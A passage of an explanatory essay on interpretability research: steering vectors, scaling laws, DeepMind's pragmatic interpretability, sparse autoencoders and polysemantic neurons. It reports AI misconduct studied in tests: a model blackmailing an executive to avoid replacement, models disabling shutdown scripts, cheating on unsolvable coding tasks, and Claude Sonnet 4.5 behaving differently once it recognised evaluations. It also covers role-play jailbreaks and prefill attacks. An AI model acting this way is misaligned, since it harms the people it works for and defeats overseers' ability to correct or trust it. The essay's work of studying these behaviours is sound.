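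This stability supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the most invariances, and here a high-level pattern remained usable while training changed the weights. But the earliest vectors were at an angle of roughly 73 degrees to the final ones. They were clearly related, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, but far from identical. A vector can therefore steer a model without being the exact direction the model uses to represent the trait.

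In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction associated with the helpful character that chat models normally play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, was close to the main direction along which the roles differed. The roles fell in nearly the same order along that main direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

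In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In another experiment, models that had moved further from the Assistant end tended to give more harmful answers to the next question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance only roughly predicted harm, since the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

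Lu and colleagues also used the axis to limit the drift, by applying this rule at several layers:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is a threshold. If the score h · v falls below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. The rule was tested on role-playing jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules by adopting a character. In Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers to these prompts by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of maths, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on such tests, which may make the effect look larger than it would be on new ones. Without the rule, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three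 models, so roughly a quarter to a third would probably still work with it.

These results are good evidence that people can choose a useful intervention without mechanistic understanding, since Lu and colleagues did not need to know which circuits produce the Assistant's character.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted the average across all emotions. To reduce unwanted differences like the formality in the example above, they also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and steered it with the emotion directions while it read some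 of the options. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised an activity's Elo rating by an average of 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would mean that the model chose an activity about 77% of the time instead of half the time.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) also reports that steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, and so did not reveal what was driving its behaviour. Gao had argued that researchers need to look inside a model when its behaviour is misleading, and here they could do so without tracing a circuit.

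However, researchers who know a direction cannot always predict what stronger steering along it will do. In a fictional scenario, an early version of the model learned that a company planned to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but adding a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage.

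### Scaling laws

Researchers can predict some facts about a network without looking at its activations at all. A *scaling law* is an equation that relates a network's loss to the resources that went into training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, used this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β by training more than 400 models and fitting the equation to the results. They put α at about 0.34, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the A/N^α term to a little less than half its size.

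Such equations can be accurate far beyond the models used to fit them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) place scaling laws alongside Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws for planets, which also described simple regularities before anyone could explain them.

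Scaling laws show that researchers can predict something important about a network, its loss, without mechanistic understanding. But the loss is an average over a vast amount of text, and a model can reduce it by learning spelling, chemistry or the style of a con artist, so a scaling law doesn't show which of these the model has learned. OpenAI could also predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but it reported that other abilities were hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse at judging whether a bet was wise from its odds rather than its outcome, but GPT-4 did much better.

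The equation is even less informative about rare behaviour, because a model with a hidden trigger, like the date in the code experiment, could have almost the same average loss as a safe model. It also doesn't help researchers repair a fault, except by letting them estimate how much a larger model or more data would lower the overall loss.

### What physics shows

Zou and colleagues support their approach with *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the basic laws of physics, but he denied that people could work out the rest of science from those laws. He argued that large collections of particles need their own concepts and laws, so psychology is not just applied biology, nor biology just applied chemistry.

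One of his examples is ammonia, a molecule in which a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen flips from one side to the other tens of billions of times a second, so over time it spends equal time on each side. Sugar molecules are much larger and in practice never flip into their mirror images. The same quantum laws apply to both molecules and are the same for both mirror images, but a sugar molecule does not show that symmetry.

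Anderson argued that lower-level knowledge is insufficient, which is a good reason to doubt that facts about neurons alone will explain behaviour. His argument is a weaker reason to ignore neurons, because lower-level knowledge could still be necessary. His own explanation of why sugar and ammonia differ depends on the size and motion of their atoms.

Thermodynamics is a better precedent for starting with large-scale patterns. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. He wrongly thought heat was a fluid that can't be created or destroyed, but his conclusion about efficiency survived. Decades later, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann developed statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the motion of molecules. Simon and colleagues add that steam engines came before thermodynamics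 and helped motivate it, much as people now build neural networks largely by trial and error and look for the theory afterwards.

Yet some important questions about gases required molecular theory. For example, engineers could measure how much heat it takes to warm a gas by one degree, but they could not derive the figure from thermodynamics alone. Thermodynamics also works partly because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so their individual motions average out. Each neuron in a trained network has its own weights, and a few neurons might implement a hidden trigger that has no counterpart in a gas. Averages are therefore a safer guide to a network's overall performance than to its rare failures.

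Physicists' methods are still useful for studying how networks learn. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) surveys research that treats the formation of a network's representations as a collective phenomenon, using ideas such as phase transitions, which are sudden changes like the freezing of water. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of this kind to predict broad statistics of training and performance, but not to replace the study of circuits. They hope it will be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability will be the biology, with each helping the other.

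### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Brains are the closest comparison to neural networks, and neuroscientists have often struggled to explain behaviour from recordings of neurons. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording wondered whether the field's methods were partly to blame. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they tried common neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had its full wiring diagram and could record every transistor and disable any of them.

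"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling 3,510 transistors in a simulated chip, one at a time, and checking whether each of three video games would still start. About 1,560 were essential to all three games, and a similar number made no difference to any. Some were essential to only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use, but a careless researcher might have concluded from these results that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

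Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although their function was not directly related to brightness. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in different regions of the chip and found rhythms like those in brain recordings. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few main patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. They concluded that their methods had found real structure in the data but had not explained how the chip processes information.

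Supporters of mechanistic research often answer comparisons with the brain by pointing out that researchers can read every number in a network. Because of this access, Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle is complexity. Complete access is a good reason not to assume that interpretability will progress as slowly as neuroscience. But it doesn't answer Jonas and Kording's argument, because they had complete access to the chip they studied.

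Jonas and Kording's study counts against poor methods much more than against detail. An engineer who understands the 6502 knows how transistors form logic gates, how gates form adders and memory registers, and how those parts carry out instructions. That understanding includes both the transistors and the concepts that connect them to the chip's behaviour, but the methods of neuroscience didn't supply those concepts. Large-scale methods did no better. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of thousands of transistors to a few patterns, much as researchers look for the main directions in a layer's activations, they recovered only fragments of how the chip works.

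The comparison with networks is also imperfect. The chip's transistors stay the same whichever game it runs, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are stored in separate memory, so nobody could explain the game from the transistors alone. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so they are a more sensible place to look for the cause of a particular behaviour. Some circuit research also goes further than disabling parts one at a time, such as Elhage and colleagues' test of induction heads on random tokens.

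Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers can do this with Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023. Tracr converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check if a method recovers the program. The same test works whether the method starts from single neurons or from patterns across a whole layer.

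## The case for understanding only as much as a task requires

Researchers can choose an important problem first and let it determine how much detail to look for, so they don't have to decide in advance whether to start from circuits or from large-scale patterns. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this pragmatic approach in December 2025. The team had previously aimed for complete reverse engineering, but now wanted more interpretability researchers, though not all, to work this way.

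### From a goal to a method

The team starts with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as detecting deception in future systems. They then choose a proxy task, such as catching a current model when it lies about having faked a test. They judge the proxy by whether success would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

They then start with the easiest methods. They can change the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, train a probe or add a steering vector. They can also use a prefill attack, in which they write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. They develop something more complicated only if these methods fail.

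For projects that start from curiosity instead, the team recommends choosing a setting that resembles future systems in important ways and exploring it freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. The researchers then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they usually move on.

The team accepts that detail can help, and it would welcome a very complicated technique that beat simpler ones on a task that matters. But it denies that interpretability needs a nearly complete account of a model to be useful. It also thinks that people with interpretability experience have an advantage, because they are used to working with activations and testing rival explanations. Its position is therefore compatible with the view that some first-hand knowledge of mechanisms improves a researcher's judgement.

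### Why the team gave up complete reverse engineering

Some of the team's reasons concern the models themselves. A modern language model may write pages of reasoning, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and use software tools, so an explanation of how it computes one token covers only a small part of the process. Features may share neurons across several layers as well as within one, and self-repair makes the results of ablation hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained, and researchers who build larger ones find new concepts in what was previously left over. Developers can build networks that are easier to interpret, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

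Meanwhile, researchers with a very incomplete understanding of networks had obtained useful results, including evidence that models plan ahead. The team interprets this to mean that networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. A chess-playing network, for instance, might have a clear representation of the board and thousands of small rules about particular positions. The team wants to find out how much it can do with the legible structure while ignoring the heuristics or limiting their effects. It says its change of direction doesn't depend on this interpretation.

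The picture fits the field's record, but that record can't show how much the tail matters, because researchers report the structure they managed to find. Wiblin raised with Nanda the worry that deception could be in the 10% of a model that nobody understands. Nanda agreed that interpretability could not rule this out and doubted that any other safety technique could. He would settle for finding deception fairly reliably and combining several imperfect safeguards.

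### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda (2025) concluded in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem.

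Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's own account of its tests, supports the outline of this story but not every detail. The 0% comes from 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of payments it had received. It did nothing wrong in any of them, but over 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

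The researchers then tried fourteen vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, and four came from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from each vector and repeated the test. They also ran similar experiments on two other sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Remarked on a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with steering |
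|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% figure is therefore roughly the largest effect of any vector on one of three sets, not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it thought a situation was real. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbling the model's answers, and choosing the most effective of fourteen vectors also tends to exaggerate the effect. But steering may have removed only some of the model's suspicion, which would make the figure too low. Even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11% on the same scenarios without steering.

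Anthropic also considered whether steering had caused the misbehaviour in some other way. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, its researchers steered with random directions for comparison, using ten random features from the autoencoder. None of these produced a misaligned action. The random features had the same length as the other autoencoder features, but the vectors made from pairs of prompts varied in length, so the comparison is less informative about those vectors, which are the kind Google DeepMind praises.

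A vector may also have combined awareness of tests with a disposition to behave ethically, so subtracting it would weaken both. The prompts didn't mention right or wrong, which makes this less likely, but Anthropic could not exclude it. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning too. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, although it normally reasoned aloud before misbehaving in such tests.

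The researchers also looked for evidence without steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features associated with fake or fictional content predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic had good evidence that some of Sonnet's good behaviour depended on representing its situation as artificial, but did not know how. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspected that recognising a test made the model think harder about its ethical principles. So Google DeepMind's statement that Sonnet behaved well in order to pass goes further than the evidence. The difference affects what developers should do next, because a model that needs reminding of its principles is much less worrying than one that is deceiving its examiners. Partial understanding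 was enough to show that the test scores were misleading, but not to tell these two possibilities apart.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

The team's own example didn't involve activations. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had found that some models interfere with attempts to switch them off. In its experiment, a model solves maths problems on a computer and requests each new one with a command. Partway through, it learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown, which it can prevent by disabling a script. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

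Nanda told Wiblin he had worried that this was real self-preservation. His colleague Sen Rajamanoharan investigated by reading Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In some runs, the model reasoned that it couldn't finish its ten problems if the computer shut down. In others, it found the problems suspiciously easy and guessed that the script was the real puzzle.

Written reasoning can be misleading. Nanda described research in which reversing the order of two elements in a question about atomic numbers led models to give inconsistent answers, and the models justified each answer without mentioning the order. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, the team therefore tested its explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown by changing the prompt. The resistance disappeared when the prompt gave shutdown priority over the task, and also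 when it said that another model would finish the problems. Gemini even cooperated when told that the team would delete it after the task and replace it with a better model. A model acting mainly to preserve itself should have resisted that plan most. The team concluded that Gemini had been making a misguided attempt to complete its main task.

This conclusion is well supported for Gemini, but the experiments do not rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation. In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one commenter suggested that the model might see staying on as useful for many goals but not think this justified disobeying a clear instruction. Another replied that the model needed only to care about its current task, for which staying on was obviously useful. On either view, the model would stop resisting if instructed to put shutdown first. The prompt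 about deletion is better evidence against a general desire to survive, but it also included a request to let the deletion happen.

The explanation may not extend to other models. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade's original report, found that OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted shutdown under clearer instructions, the strongest of which gave shutdown priority over everything else. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, confirms that clear wording matters. But it also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions, and ambiguity about priorities doesn't obviously explain that. The team knew enough to predict and prevent the behaviour in one model without knowing which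 internal parts produced it.

### What reconstruction error did not measure

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was part of what convinced it that researchers need proxy tasks. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve them, in the hope that they would provide an interpretable description of any activation. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction for one feature in the learned list, fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Most of the fᵢ are zero. The *reconstruction error* is the squared distance between the original and the approximation, ‖h − ĥ‖². The team compared designs by how small an error each achieved with a given number of active features.

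A perfect reconstruction from a few meaningful features would have been a great success, but nobody knew what to conclude from a slightly smaller error. An autoencoder can also score well with the wrong features. Suppose two features always occur together in the training data at the same strength. The autoencoder could learn a single direction for the pair instead of separating them, and it would still reconstruct the activations perfectly, with fewer features than the true description.

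*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has since measured how large this gap can be, using artificial data built from features chosen in advance. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh also warn that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about.

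The team learned more by using the autoencoders for a task. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. The prediction failed when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested it in the study of harmful intent that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite. Autoencoders also performed poorly when researchers used them to make models forget dangerous knowledge. In March 2025 the team cut back its fundamental research on autoencoders. It still considered them useful, but not enough to justify the field's level of investment.

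Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For example, they helped reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders have a mixed record because they are much better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Researchers who already know the concept can collect examples of it and train a probe instead.

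The Sonnet audit fits this distinction better than it fits Nanda's verdict that the elaborate methods were useless. Anthropic used an autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one, and found that features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content had become more active on its tests. This was one of two findings that led the researchers to focus on test awareness. The other was that the model increasingly mentioned tests in its answers, so they might have focused on test awareness even without the autoencoder.

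Reconstruction error still matters to people who want a complete account, because an account that leaves out much of an activation is incomplete. They need a low error, though it is far from sufficient. The team's more controversial proposal is that people should judge ambitious research by its practical results too, which would count against a project that needed many years to produce any.

### Curiosity and planned research

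Richard Ngo objected to this way of choosing research in a comment under Google DeepMind's post. He argued that people who always ask how their research will have an impact tend to avoid the open-ended questions that lead to important discoveries. As in his reply to Charbel-Raphaël, he stressed that breakthroughs are hard to foresee and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Ngo feared that pragmatic interpretability would become engineering with no prospect of explaining intelligence, or would shift to collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. But he considered it more principled than much of the other safety research he criticised.

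Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the incremental approaches Ngo distrusted. The team concedes in its post that short deadlines may sacrifice some breakthroughs, and that its members disagree about how much this matters. But the team thinks researchers already favour curiosity-driven projects because they enjoy them, so one more person would probably do more good on a practical problem. It also sees the two-week limit mainly as a reminder to stop and think. Researchers can continue if they are making progress, or try a different approach to the same problem.

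Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about what a typical researcher should do, because the curious people we remember are the ones who succeeded. Neither side estimates how often unplanned research fails. But the post does include an example that supports Ngo. The researchers who discovered the Assistant Axis spent a month or two exploring the vague question of what the Assistant is, and the team admits that they might have got nowhere if they had started with a proxy task. They worked with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who generally explores first and uses tasks to check the results.

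*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues for open-ended research with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, glassmakers on the island of Murano were making spectacles, a very useful invention. In 1609, Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, built his own with lenses of Murano glass, and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the instrument could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

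A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves around the Sun. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, agreed and revised the essay. The revised story is closer to the team's advice to explore where important discoveries seem likely. But Bau and the team still disagree about the purpose of the research. The team wants results within about ten years that make advanced AI safer, whereas Bau also wants to know what thinking, belief and meaning are. An intervention that works without explaining anything doesn't show what a belief consists of inside a network.

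### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different concern, that people who try to pursue both understanding and practical results will end up pursuing only the results. Interpretability methods take extra work, but they have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model. A project that teaches people something about the model may therefore be dropped if it doesn't beat those simpler methods. The essay recommends committing either to understanding the model or to getting practical results.

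A team at Google DeepMind answers that a task can itself test understanding. For instance, two researchers it supervised wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared the trained model's predictions with those of the original model, before that training. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the trained model goes back to check its work. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the original model was fairly good at checking too. They guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to check. To test this, they let the original model write the answers and used the trained one only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

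This experiment improved a score, but its main value was to test an explanation that could have been wrong. The researchers did not trace the circuits that determine when the model goes back, so such an explanation may need little detail.

Some tasks are easier to pass without understanding the model. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to find it. Google DeepMind regards this as a good proxy for understanding a model, but notes that the investigators had access to data that included the suspicious training documents. Some of the investigators' solutions were essentially sophisticated text searches, which might not work on a model whose hidden goal was not trained in deliberately.

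*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the team's proposal, identifies the general problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to optimise it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss a competent liar. The team proposes to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the proxy without achieving the goal. This should catch the flaws people can think of, but it would not resolve the essay's concern about which projects survive.

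### Whether simple methods will keep working

Methods that work on current models may also stop working as models become more capable. One commenter under Google DeepMind's post expected this to happen to prefill attacks, because a clever model could notice that somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. He suggested training current models to recognise prefilled text, to see which methods still worked. Nanda supports experiments like this, which test one specific prediction, but prefers to study problems that arise naturally in real models when he can.

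The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models. It plans to keep testing methods on the most capable models available and to look for better methods as the old ones fail. This plan is reasonable if failures are easy to recognise, but steering against test awareness may already have produced a case where it is unclear whether the method failed.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's use of the method on Claude Opus 4.5, which it released about two months after Sonnet 4.5. Steering again made the model mention tests less often, but this time it had little effect on the rate of misaligned behaviour. Hua tentatively attributes the difference to training. Anthropic had stopped training the model on scenarios that resembled its tests and had taught it to think more carefully about the consequences of its answers, so the model may have relied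 less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

One reply to Hua is that steering might make a model talk less about tests without removing the awareness that affects its behaviour. If so, the low rate of misbehaviour in Opus 4.5 would be no more reassuring than Sonnet's original 0%. Researchers who knew how recognising a test had changed Sonnet's behaviour could check whether the same process was affecting Opus. Without that knowledge, they can't easily tell whether the simple method has failed and they need a more detailed understanding.

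## Can individual neurons be understood?

Researchers can understand a network from its smallest parts up only if people can interpret those parts. Many neurons in InceptionV1 seemed interpretable, and Olah and colleagues were surprised by how approachable the network was at this scale. But one neuron, labelled 4e:55, responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron and helped persuade many researchers to stop using neurons as their basic unit. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron.

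### How two neurons can hold five features

According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons let a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and would use up many of them on details such as a dog's face. The network could represent far more if each concept were a pattern across several neurons.

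Take two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative, and plot one activation horizontally and the other vertically. Only two features can have perpendicular directions in this plane, but five can fit if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Call them dog, apple, heart, boat and lamp, in that order around the pentagon. Their directions are

dₖ = (cos 72°k, sin 72°k), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

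A later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present in an activation h by computing h · dₖ. If the input contains only a dog, then h = d₀. The score is 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and lamp, and −0.81 for heart and boat. The scores for the four absent features are called interference. The layer can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every score and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves only dog, with a score of 0.69.

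This fails when a dog and a heart appear together. The activation is then d₀ + d₂, so dog and heart each score 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while apple, which lies between them, scores 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction only apple is left, so the network misses the dog and the heart and detects an apple that isn't there.

Such collisions matter less if the features are rare. If each of the five appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.1% of inputs. If each appears in half of all inputs, the figure is 81%. Larger networks also have much more room for features. A layer with 10,000 neurons has only 10,000 perpendicular directions, but two random directions typically have an interference score of about 0.01, so the layer can hold many more than 10,000 features with little interference.

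Someone who studied only the first neuron in the example would be confused, because it activates for unrelated inputs. Its activation is 1 for a dog and 0.31 for an apple or a lamp. According to the hypothesis, the cat and car neuron looks strange for the same reason.

But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen, the simplest of which needs only two neurons and two features. Suppose one feature activates both neurons equally, and the other raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's by the same amount. The features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons. Each neuron still responds to both features, so the cat and car neuron doesn't prove superposition by itself.

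### From neurons to learned features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find features that are spread across many neurons. In InceptionV1, they used the method to split some polysemantic neurons into features with narrower meanings. It also worked on large language models, where neurons with a single clear meaning had seemed rare. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that in 2024 Anthropic announced it had found millions of features in one layer of its Claude 3 Sonnet model. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated answers.

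Learned features turned out to match their labels only loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Researchers have also found that autoencoders can produce readable-looking features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a feature that a person can label may not be one that the network learned in training.

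Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took another look at neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers, are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders. Roughly, this means that researchers who trace a computation through neurons don't need more parts than those who trace it through learned features. The result weakens one reason for preferring autoencoders, but a circuit of only fifty neurons may still be baffling if nobody can tell what each neuron does.

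### A V shape shared by cats and cars

Cammarata makes a bolder claim about readability in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works, published it on 15 October 2026. He did much to create the view he now rejects. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, started OpenAI's effort to label neurons automatically. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, would benefit if networks were easy to interpret.

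*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata on how he changed his mind. Cammarata opened the grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times and spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might have in common. He decided that the neuron detects a V shape, like the outline of a cat's pointed face or of a car's front seen at an angle. He had already studied the model for thousands of hours without noticing this pattern.

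The best evidence for this reading comes from images that contain neither cats nor cars. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If the network had simply combined cats and cars in one neuron because they rarely appear together, we would have no reason to expect the neuron to respond to pool tables.

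The cats' legs in the original description fit a V shape less obviously. Cammarata also revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes. Researchers could test the stronger claim by comparing the neuron's response to cats with its response to equally sharp Vs in other objects. If cats consistently produced a stronger response, "V shape" would explain why cats and cars share a neuron but would not fully describe what the neuron detects.

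Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons of this kind in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. If he is right, they may also explain some of the mixing that Olah and colleagues saw when the network spread its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, because those neurons might be detecting something that cars and dogs have in common.

However, a clever person can find a common theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic account of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks random, but Italy makes or grows everything on it. Italy produces so many things, though, that the label "Italian products" would fit many random lists too. To test the label, a researcher would have to predict new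 cases, for instance that the neuron will respond to an Italian motorcycle but not to a German sports car. Cammarata's V-shape label leads to predictions like this, and the pool table and snail's shell are the kind of evidence it needs.

### Growth instead of packing

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and grows to detect related ones during training. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron combined two unrelated patterns.

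Superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions about which features share a neuron. A network that saves space by superposition should combine features that seldom occur together, because those rarely interfere. "diy" and "do it yourself" often occur on the same page, so they would be poor candidates for sharing a neuron. If features in the same neuron were usually related in meaning and often occurred together, that would be good evidence for Cammarata's explanation, but the "iy" neuron is only one example, and he chose it.

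He also allows in the essay that a neuron may look polysemantic because researchers have poor tools or have used them to write poor explanations, because the network learned badly, because the neuron generalised, or because of superposition. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* summarises his reasons for thinking that older networks looked especially messy. Their designs made it hard for deep layers to learn well, the tools for visualising neurons were imperfect, and some tests could not distinguish a plausible explanation from a correct one.

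One of his cases shows how a neuron can seem arbitrary because of a limitation in the tool or the observer. In one of the most advanced language models, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also produced "pr". The model had apparently learned to recognise the same pattern in forms that a person can't read at a glance.

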